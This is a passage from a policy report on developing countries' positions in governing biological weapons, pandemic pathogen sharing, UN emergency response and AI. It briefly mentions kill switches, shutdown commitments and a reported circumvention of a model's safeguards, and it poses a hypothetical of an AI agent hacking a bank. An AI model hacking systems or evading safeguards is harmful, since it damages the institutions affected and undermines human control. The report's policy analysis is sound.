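The working group was still meeting in December 2026. On 7 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Guterres told its members in a video address that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe "from which the world never recovers", and warned that AI could greatly increase the danger. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security group, had written in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the convention faced a "defining test". Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants new measures to cover attacks on agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks. A poor country that depends on farming would have an obvious interest in measures against attacks on agriculture.

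### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Developing countries have leverage in pandemic negotiations because they can withhold samples of new viruses. Vaccine makers need these samples, or at least the viruses' genetic sequences, and many dangerous outbreaks begin in poorer countries. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending most of its bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford.

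Governments responded in 2011 with an arrangement for influenza. Companies that use WHO's flu network together pay $28 million a year, and vaccine manufacturers sign contracts promising WHO part of their production in a pandemic. The companies have made their payments, but no influenza pandemic has yet tested the contracts. The arrangement did not cover coronaviruses, so it did not help during the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Sharing information quickly can also hurt a country. Soon after South African scientists reported the omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa.

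The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The agreement provides for a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system (PABS), under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of germs that could cause a pandemic. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer would aim to make 20 percent of its current production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO. The manufacturer would have to donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

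A company making 100 million doses of vaccine a month would aim to provide 20 million. At least 10 million would be free, and WHO could buy the other 10 million for countries that needed them. The agreement allows some flexibility on the doses for sale, depending on what the company can do. Developing countries have over 80 percent of the world's population, so 20 percent is still much less than their share, but it is far more specific than a promise of "the fullest possible exchange".

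The agreement leaves the details to an annex. It cannot open for signature until governments adopt that annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional organization for the Americas, and it will then need 60 ratifications. Governments had hoped to finish the annex for the May 2026 Assembly. WHO (2026) announced earlier that month that negotiators had made progress but needed more time, and the Assembly gave them up to another year. The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, welcomed the extension but wanted standard contracts as the "legal backbone" of the system. It also insisted that rules on sharing benefits carry the same weight as rules on sharing samples.

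A standard contract would protect poor countries because it would apply before a crisis, when companies still had a reason to accept it. If a company could download a sequence anonymously, it might develop a vaccine without having promised anything. But complicated conditions could slow research, or companies could get samples outside the system.

The dispute became clearer in September. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Third World Network report, describes talks about which germs the system should cover. Governments were moving towards using both a list and an assessment of newly discovered threats. Most developed countries wanted the definition to "include" these germs, which would leave room for others. Many developing countries preferred "comprised of" because they wanted a clear limit on what they would have to share.

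Countries disagreed even more over when medical products should be shared. WHO can declare an international health emergency before an outbreak becomes a pandemic, as it did for mpox in 2024, but the 20 percent target applies only in a pandemic emergency. Some developed countries wanted access to germs that might cause these smaller emergencies without committing to share medical products at that stage. A developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that without early benefits his side "will not be able to take obligations to share" samples and sequences. The objection is reasonable, because a vaccine is most useful while an outbreak is still small, and the country that reported it may need doses long before the rest of the world is in danger.

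Many countries, most of them developed, wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a germ with pandemic potential. The EU worried that a government might keep quiet if it saw no immediate risk. Other countries wanted to assess the risk first, because a scientist might find a new virus in remote wildlife that was not infecting people. Governments broadly accepted that a country would assess the germ, notify WHO, make the material available through approved laboratories or databases, and label it so that others could trace it, but they had not agreed that any of these steps would be legally binding.

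After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments again promised to have the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Until the agreement is in force, developing countries have no guaranteed share of the vaccines for a new pandemic other than influenza.

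The United States did not help conclude the agreement because it had announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025. It left a year later. Its absence is a serious gap because many of the largest vaccine and drug companies are American. These companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would have no duty under the agreement to encourage them, and in an emergency it might keep their products at home.

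### The Emergency Platform

In 2021 Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform to coordinate the response to "complex global shocks", events that harm much of the world and affect several sectors at once. It would bring together governments, UN bodies, development banks, companies and others. In *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, 2023), he asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene a platform automatically. Possible causes of such shocks included pandemics, biological accidents, a collapse of digital networks and a major event in space. The platform would be a set of procedures, not a permanent organization.

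Guterres asked governments to let a UN official decide that an emergency had begun and call on them for help. Participants would have to make clear commitments and be accountable for them. In return, he promised that those with the means would support the most vulnerable, although the proposal included no fund. He had COVID-19 in mind, when vaccines were distributed unevenly and many developing countries could not get enough finance.

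Most governments saw some value in the proposed UN emergency platform. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, found that its most vocal supporters were Western and Northern European countries and its strongest critics were mainly in the G77 and China, though none seemed to reject it entirely. Some critics suspected that a crisis would count as global only if it hurt rich countries. A debt crisis, for example, can devastate dozens of poor countries without causing much alarm in Washington or Brussels. The proposal set no numerical thresholds, so the Secretary-General would have had to judge each case after consultations.

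Other objections were about sovereignty and money. Some governments feared intervention in their internal affairs and insisted on the consent of the countries affected. Hoffman also reports that some G77 members wanted whoever caused a shock, including through carbon emissions, to pay for dealing with it. This is the reasoning behind common but differentiated responsibilities. Critics doubted that another coordinating procedure would help much without new money, when UN humanitarian appeals were already falling 35 to 45 percent short.

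Earlier, developing countries had pressed the UN to postpone preparations for the summit that would decide on the platform and other reforms. According to Devex's *Global south thwarts UN future summit plans*, they wanted the UN to concentrate in 2023 on its existing development goals, which were badly off track. Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024) published extracts from statements made at a closed meeting on the draft Pact for the Future in May 2024. Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for more on poverty and hunger, practical help to achieve the goals, and a full reference to the Rio principles. Cuba said it could not endorse the platform until its design and functions were clear, while the United States welcomed the plan to develop procedures for it.

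Worries about sovereignty also arose in the North. Brett Schaefer of the conservative Heritage Foundation called the platform a "stunning attempted power grab" that would undermine American sovereignty, according to the Stimson Center, an American research group.

The Secretary-General's proposed powers shrank with almost every draft:

| Date | What the text provided |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Standing authority for the Secretary-General to convene a platform automatically |
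| May 2024 | A request to convene temporary platforms in future shocks and to write procedures for them |
| July 2024 | A request to write procedures with governments, including rules for starting and ending a platform, and a reference to "national ownership and consent" |
| September 2024 | A request to "consider approaches" within existing authorities, with no mention of a platform |

As adopted, *The Pact for the Future* (United Nations, 2024) kept the definition of a complex global shock but added that an armed conflict does not by itself count as one. Earlier drafts upheld the Secretary-General's role to "coordinate" the whole multilateral system, and the final text changed this to "promote the coordination of" it. Governments negotiated much of the text in private, so their public statements show which of them had doubts about the platform but not which insisted on removing it.

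Russia was still dissatisfied when leaders met to adopt the Pact on 22 September 2024. It proposed an amendment against UN interference in countries' internal affairs, supported by Iran, Venezuela, Nicaragua and others. Congo opposed the amendment for the African Group (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 22 September 2024*, 2024). The Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. African governments were defending a UN reform against a large power, as they had in the 2012 dispute over UNEP.

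The practical loss may have been small, because Guterres can still act without the platform. In 2022 he set up a group on food, energy and finance without any standing authority, recruited six heads of state and government to champion it, and got the Assembly's approval afterwards. He can do something similar again. This makes the critics' fears look exaggerated, but it also weakens the argument that the UN needed the platform. The follow-up has been modest. The United Nations' progress page, *Action 54(a)*, lists an internal task team and a short paper, both completed by mid-2025, and consultations with governments planned for the end of that year.

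### Why some promises worked better than others

| | Asked of developing countries | Offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No weapons, and inspections | Peaceful technology and talks on disarmament | Nearly universal membership, but disputes over exports and disarmament |
| Biological weapons | No weapons, as for every member | Exchange of equipment and knowledge | Nearly universal membership, but no inspections after the US rejection in 2001 |
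| Pandemics | Fast sharing of samples and sequences | A share of vaccines, treatments and tests | Agreement adopted in 2025, annex unfinished |
| Global emergencies | A stronger UN role in convening a response | Solidarity, but no new money | No platform in the final Pact |

Promised benefits did most to secure agreement on pandemics. Developing countries are very unlikely to accept a duty to share samples without a share of the vaccines, and they have so far refused to settle the duty before the benefits. Governments can check whether the 20 percent target is met, just as they can check whether the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has paid them. The two weapons treaties set no amounts or deadlines, and no independent body decides whether an exporter has refused too much. A country that feels cheated can complain at the next conference, but only after it has given up the weapons.

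Most developing countries never had a serious prospect of building a bomb, and they are safer if their neighbours have none, so they did not necessarily make a bad bargain on weapons. A treaty of this kind can survive disappointment over technology because its members still want the limits on weapons. The same is only partly true of sharing pathogen samples. The whole world benefits from early warning, but the country that gives it may face travel bans while it waits for a vaccine.

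Export controls are the closest equivalent here to the trade barriers that developing countries feared from a World Environment Organization. In both weapons treaties, countries that had the technology set their own rules in smaller groups, much as the EU later did with its carbon charge. But these groups also include countries outside the North, such as Argentina, Mexico, South Africa and China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Governments in the South have been less critical of such groups once they could join them.

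Developing countries' insistence on benefits protects their bargaining position, but it would leave their people unprotected if a new coronavirus emerged before the annex was complete. Rich countries could shorten the wait by offering a share of medical products in smaller emergencies, a much smaller concession than 20 percent of production in a pandemic.

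## What do developing countries ask of international AI governance?

Developing countries have less bargaining power over AI than over new viruses. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, and they don't depend on samples from Indonesia or South Africa, as virus researchers do. But developing countries are customers, and they hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. So far they have used those votes mainly to ask for help in using and building AI. Some have only recently begun to ask for strict controls as well.

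Their positions appear in several documents, none of them legally binding:

| Date | Document or event | Who led it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | Consensus, with more than 120 sponsors |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | China | Consensus, with more than 140 sponsors |
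| July 2024 | Continental AI Strategy | African Union | Endorsed by African governments |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain | Consensus |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | India | Endorsed by nearly 90 countries and organizations |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva | El Salvador and Estonia | A summary by the two chairs |

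In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI, both of which included promises of help for developing countries. The resolutions, the panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian AI.

### Development first

Uruguay spoke for the developing countries at the Geneva Dialogue. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and listed better schools, hospitals, farms and public services among the possible gains. It wanted governments to respect each country's sovereignty and "policy space", the freedom to choose its own policies. The group accepted that AI should be safe and subject to human oversight, but insisted that such principles come with "concrete support" so that all countries could apply them.

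This is close to the position developing countries took before the 1972 Stockholm conference, but this time they met little resistance. The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, already includes helping to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides.

The statement contains nothing about frontier models or pre-release testing of them. It also leaves out common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle the G77 fought to keep in environmental texts, perhaps partly because it fits AI less well. Rich countries have not yet done damage with AI comparable to their part in climate change, so the case for making them pay rests mainly on their wealth and their companies' earnings.

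The African Union's strategy has a similar balance. One of its five focus areas is minimizing risks, and the other four are benefits, capabilities, investment and cooperation. The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety, and the first held in a developing country. India shifted the emphasis to access. The summit's declaration includes a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. It committed its signatories to very little, which made it easy for the United States, China and Britain to endorse it.

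### Computing power, models and data

AI companies train and run their models on large numbers of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. The estimate covered only a minority of the world's capacity, so the shares are approximate. Also in 2025, Oxford University researchers found that only 32 countries, about one in six, had data centres specialized for AI.

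AI use is even more lopsided. The think tank RAND found, in an analysis cited by Third World Network, that American models received about 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 percent. These figures probably understate China's share because they exclude people who use AI through other apps or run a free model on their own machines.

The G77 wants technology transfer and "fair access to data and digital infrastructure". It says the next divide will be over the capacity to shape technology, not just to use it. For example, a country that rents a foreign chatbot for its hospitals may be unable to change or check it, or to keep it running if the company withdraws.

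Data also raises a question of fairness. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that developing countries could become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own national data, and called for benefit sharing. The argument resembles the one over virus samples. But a government can refuse to send a sample to a laboratory, whereas AI companies have already collected much of what people publish online. Governments have more bargaining power over data they still control, such as health and land records.

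Language differences give developing countries a safety reason to demand local capacity. A brief by the UN's scientific panel, described by allAfrica (2026), recommends that countries test models in their own languages, because models perform far worse in many of them and can be less safe. Local testers are much more likely than a developer in California to notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice in a Caribbean creole.

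Few poor countries could do this testing today. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

### Money and training

The G77's request for money in Geneva was milder than its demands on the environment, where it has called for "new and additional" resources for decades. In Geneva it asked governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into practice, wording that comes from an earlier UN compromise and leaves donors free to pay nothing.

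The largest announcements are hard to compare, because some are targets and others are business plans:

| Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $400 million | Initial funding for Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies launched in Paris |
| April 2025 | $60 billion | Target for an Africa AI Fund, set at a summit in Kigali |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | Promise by the United Arab Emirates for AI projects in Africa |
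| February 2026 | $3 billion | Target that UN Secretary-General Guterres set for a global fund |
| February 2026 | $50 billion by 2030 | Microsoft's planned investment in the Global South |

Adding up the figures in the table would be misleading. Microsoft expects to earn money from its data centres and will build them where customers can pay. The UN fund is the only entry meant to serve every developing country, and in late November 2026 the UN still described it as a proposal.

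Even if the UN fund reached its $3 billion target, it would not buy much computing power. Divided equally among the G77's 134 members, the money would come to about $22 million each. At $30,000 per chip, a country could buy around 750 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or engineers. The largest American clusters have hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The money would go further on testing, training and shared facilities.

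China has offered training instead of cash. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Split evenly among G77 members, that is seven or eight places a year for each country. The G77 has asked for lasting support for universities, research centres and regulators, not only isolated courses.

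### Freedom from export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with a rule covering the rest of the world. It would have let eighteen allies buy freely, blocked almost all sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and limited large purchases by everyone else, including India, Brazil and Kenya. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

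The rule put Poland, Switzerland and Israel in the middle group too, so it did not simply divide North from South. But it showed developing countries that one government could decide how much computing power they could have. They had made similar complaints about nuclear and biological equipment.

Among developing countries, China has objected most strongly to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Its Global AI Governance Initiative opposed both in October 2023. The G77 had also rejected technological monopolies a month earlier, at a summit in Havana. The G77's 2026 statement in Geneva does not mention export controls.

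US controls on advanced chips matter much less to a very poor country than to China. Under the 2025 rule, orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would not have counted towards a country's limit. At $30,000 each, 1,700 chips would cost about $51 million, more than many governments could spend on them. Richer countries in the South have made their own arrangements with Washington, which in November 2025 let companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security conditions.

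### A voice, and a place to use it

In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the South, belonged to none. The G77 therefore calls the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for AI.

The two new UN bodies partly meet this demand. The panel has 40 scientists, no more than two of them from any one country, and one of its two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The same rule applies to the chairs of the Dialogue. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour. Only Paraguay and the United States, which called the panel an overreach, voted against.

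Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Geneva meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. But the Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and the panel advises governments without telling them what to do. The G77 worried that the Dialogue might become just "another annual meeting".

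Distance is again a problem. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which lead the Dialogue's secretariat, are based in Paris and Geneva. In April the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend. It did not ask in July for a headquarters in the South, perhaps because there was no new headquarters to compete for until nine days after the Dialogue ended.

### China's organization in Shanghai

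On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Besides China, the founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The report, from China's state news agency, does not mention voting rules, a budget or any power to inspect companies. WAICO is less than six months old, which is too new to judge by its results.

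Xi Jinping presented the new intergovernmental organization for AI cooperation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). It matches several of the South's requests. It treats AI as a development issue, its founders come largely from outside the West, and China is offering training. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their models, so a government can run them without a contract that a foreign supplier might cancel.

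Shanghai, like Nairobi, is a headquarters in the South by the UN's diplomatic labels. But Kenya had no influence over other countries' pollution when it won UNEP's headquarters, while China is one of the two leading AI powers and will have a large say in an organization that it proposed and hosts. A small member of that organization might gain training and cheap models but come to depend on Chinese suppliers instead of American ones.

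WAICO is also separate from the UN, although China belongs to the coalition that calls the UN the most legitimate forum. Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, so he evidently did not want to treat it as a rival. But its 29 countries make up only about 15 percent of the UN's members. A ministry with two AI specialists may also struggle to follow meetings in Geneva and Shanghai as well as those that Western governments organize.

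### Who joined the safety initiatives?

Most of the safety initiatives began in Europe. In September, Norway and Finland issued a statement calling for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reaches dangerous levels of capability.

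The first signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission. Five of the countries belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan and Türkiye, which are outside the group, also signed. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed.

Brazil, India, China and the United States were not among the first signatories of the European statement. The same four countries reportedly stopped UNEP from becoming a specialized agency in 2012, when Kenya and South Africa were in favour. The overlap is suggestive, but declining to sign a statement is much weaker evidence of opposition than objecting to a text in a negotiation, and Brazil and China had just founded an organization of their own.

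France followed with the Paris Call on 9 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* listed six countries and ten companies as signatories, and Bahrain was the only developing country among them. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks after the launch, French president Emmanuel Macron counted 18 leaders and 11 AI companies.

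The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and the companies promised to be able to shut their models down. Governments recognized that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The text contains little for developing countries beyond making evaluation methods and results more accessible in different regions, and it provides no funding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak.

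### Safety and development in Bridgetown

On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries to put these into practice. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. This should reassure governments that worry about their sovereignty, but it would also leave a small country with little power over a company abroad.

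Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes when asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also thought her government should have, as a condition of the sale, a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency.

Mottley's demand relies on the power that poorer countries do have as buyers. Macron similarly argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain market access. But a company could probably do without customers in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, and the bank might need the model more than the company needs its business. The condition would put much more pressure on companies if many countries adopted it together. A kill switch also would not stop an attack from abroad, since the attacker could use a model that isn't sold in Barbados.

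Mottley also wanted every country to have a part in AI. She said that safety and inclusion could not be separated, because a country that cannot understand and oversee AI cannot protect its people (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026). Participants in Bridgetown urged support for keeping frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They also proposed that countries share regional pools of GPUs, and the summit's Call to Action included a request for more investment in the South. Pooling is sensible because fifteen countries with 750 chips each could together run a useful research centre, which few of them could do alone.

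A week later British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had already reported that Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20, a group of large economies that it will lead in 2027. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa are all members, so the compact could reach governments that did not sign in September. But most developing countries have no seat of their own. Those in Africa would depend on the African Union, which is a member, and Barbados would need an invitation.

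### Where developing countries disagree

Countries in the South have worried about extreme risks from AI for some time. Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria were among the countries that warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from AI at Britain's 2023 safety summit, although their declaration did not call for strict controls. Developing countries disagree more about who should control the technology and how much to give up for it.

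A country's own AI industry explains some of the differences, but not all. Kenya and Sierra Leone have no frontier companies, so testing rules would burden them little and might protect them from other countries' mistakes. China has leading companies to defend, and India is building up its own computing capacity and models. But the United Arab Emirates also develops AI models, and it signed the September call.

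Governments are also maintaining ties with both camps, which countries with little power of their own have good reason to do. Kazakhstan joined the Chinese-led WAICO in July, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that the organization could become a leading institution for global AI. Two months later, Kazakhstan also signed the September call.

Human rights also divide the South. The G77's Geneva statement refers to international law and to safeguards against discrimination, but does not use the words "human rights". The Freedom Online Coalition, whose 41 member countries include Ghana, Kenya and Chile, has called for AI governance to be based on international human rights law, as Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports. A government that uses AI to watch its critics may like the G77's phrase "policy space" for reasons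 unrelated to development.

The disagreement is sharpest over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty at a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023. That November, a General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the subject. India, Mali and Niger voted against it with Russia and Belarus, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those abstaining. Guterres repeated his call for a treaty in November 2026, but the Bridgetown summit did not cover military AI.

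## How would these suspicions shape a global body for catastrophic or AI risk?

Researchers were comparing AI governance with UNEP several years before the UN set up its panel and Dialogue on AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade and environmental agreements to consider whether one international organization should handle AI or whether many separate bodies would do.

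Environmental governance shows the risk of having many separate bodies, because UNEP cannot stop the treaties from working against each other. For years the ozone treaty encouraged the use of HFCs, the climate-warming replacements for CFCs, and governments did not agree to cut them until 2016. The WTO, unlike UNEP, is so powerful that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate bodies also let strong countries pick the one that suits them. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property out of UNCTAD and eventually into the trade system, despite protests from developing countries.

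Cihon and colleagues also saw dangers in a single organization. It would take a long time to create, especially if a few states had much more at stake than the rest. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. An organization can rarely have both strict rules and a large membership. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and that it was better for now to watch whether existing bodies filled the gaps.

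They treated participation mainly as a question of cost and of keeping powerful states involved. UNEP's history suggests that weaker states also need persuading, and that promising them fewer meetings does not persuade them.

The Global Challenges Foundation paid more attention to this problem in its 2021 proposal for a Global Environment Agency, which treats climate change as an existential threat. The agency could adopt binding rules by majority vote where national governments were unable or unwilling to act. The proposal attributes much of the South's distrust to rich countries' broken commitments, and one of the agency's five functions would be to build trust by holding governments to account and settling disputes. But governments would already have to trust the agency a great deal to give it such powers. The first step would be to introduce majority decisions in the UN climate talks,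 where countries have failed to agree on a voting rule since the 1990s.

No international organization can yet make AI companies follow safety rules. If governments created one that tested the most capable models, licensed their release and could order companies to withdraw them, the South would probably object. We can only infer its objections from what developing countries have said about the environment, pandemics and AI.

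### Standards and licences

A safety standard can keep out a safe product whose maker cannot afford to prove it safe. Suppose a small company in Nairobi adapts a free AI model to advise farmers, and foreign governments admit only products that an approved laboratory has tested. The nearest laboratory may be in London and charge more than the company earns, a fee that a large American developer could afford. Small steelmakers have a similar problem with the EU's carbon charge.

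The organization could test only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and require every member to accept tests done in any other member country. Regional laboratories could charge small companies little or nothing. Exempting smaller models is risky, however, because size is a poor guide to ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an open model that does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The organization would have to lower its threshold as methods improved, and each cut would subject more companies from poorer countries to testing.

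Some proposals would deliberately restrict trade. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a rough note from a research group, outlines a joint project led by the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would be "in good standing" and would get cheap access, a share in the project and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade, which is the kind of enforcement that developing countries feared from an environmental organization.

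Licences raise the related fear that rich countries will deny others technology in the name of safety. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that it had received no specific details of the security concern. The government soon lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts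 export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

The order had a plausible safety reason and applied to Germans and Japanese as well as Ghanaians. It did limited harm because the models had been out for only a few days. A similar order a year after release could leave foreign hospitals and banks without software they relied on, and their governments would have had no part in the decision.

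An international licensing body could do better by publishing its criteria, giving reasons and hearing appeals. In an emergency it might suspend a model at once, give all members its reasons within two weeks, and lift the suspension after two months unless members renewed it. But explanations can be dangerous. If the body suspended a model because there is a way around its safeguards, telling 100 governments about it may help someone use it.

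The United States would also have to stop acting alone, and it has little reason to stop while chip export licences serve its other aims. Since January 2026 it has decided case by case which advanced chips companies may sell to China, its main rival. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

### Mandate, money and headquarters

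A body that dealt only with catastrophes would face the objection developing countries made before Stockholm, that rich countries were ignoring the problems poor people already had. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) warns that if science, capital and political power concentrate in the few places that control advanced AI, much of the South might be "bypassed" rather than exploited. A safety organization could prevent every disaster without addressing this risk.

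Governments could give the organization a second branch, with a guaranteed share of the budget, to help countries use AI and protect themselves from it. The drawback, which Kennan saw in 1970, is that a watchdog with other duties is easily distracted. Choosing work that serves both purposes would limit the distraction. For example, the branch could help hospitals and banks defend themselves against cyberattacks, or help health ministries detect epidemics early. But this approach would leave out most of what the G77 has asked for, including better schools and farms.

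Safety rules also create work that a small ministry could not do without help, such as inspecting data centres, investigating incidents and writing annual reports. Governments could follow the ozone treaty by tying poor countries' duties to the money they received, and they could raise that money through a levy on computing power. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a levy of $10 a year on each would raise $171 million annually. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and would pay about $121 million of this. That is a trivial sum for them, but they and their government would probably expect influence in return.

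Making duties depend on funding also leaves gaps, since a government that received too little could let an unsafe data centre operate. The organization should therefore excuse poor countries only from duties that they would have to pay for themselves, such as reporting. It should still require inspections of very large data centres, because the owners can afford them.

Developing countries would also ask why another headquarters should go to Geneva, London or Washington. Governments could put the secretariat in Nairobi and station inspectors near the companies. The secretariat would then be far from most of the specialists, and posts might end up in Europe, as many of UNEP's climate posts have.

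Forethought's plan would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and give the leaders of every founding member switches that could shut them down. Giving the African Union such a switch would probably increase African influence more than hosting the secretariat would, but it would also add one more set of people who could use the switch by mistake or under pressure.

### What could rich countries share?

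Most of these answers cost money, and several researchers have suggested that rich countries offer a share of AI's benefits in return for cooperation on safety. The fullest study, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), describes three things that countries or companies could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and training; access to finished systems; and the financial proceeds.

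Their suggested bargain resembles the nuclear one, because countries would receive benefits for taking part in international safety measures. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an undated essay, argues from the American side that benefit sharing could enable agreements that help every country that signs.

Markets may provide some of these benefits anyway. The best-known chatbots were available in most countries by January 2025, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models such as Llama 2. But a standard $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Using these tools also requires electricity, internet access and skills.

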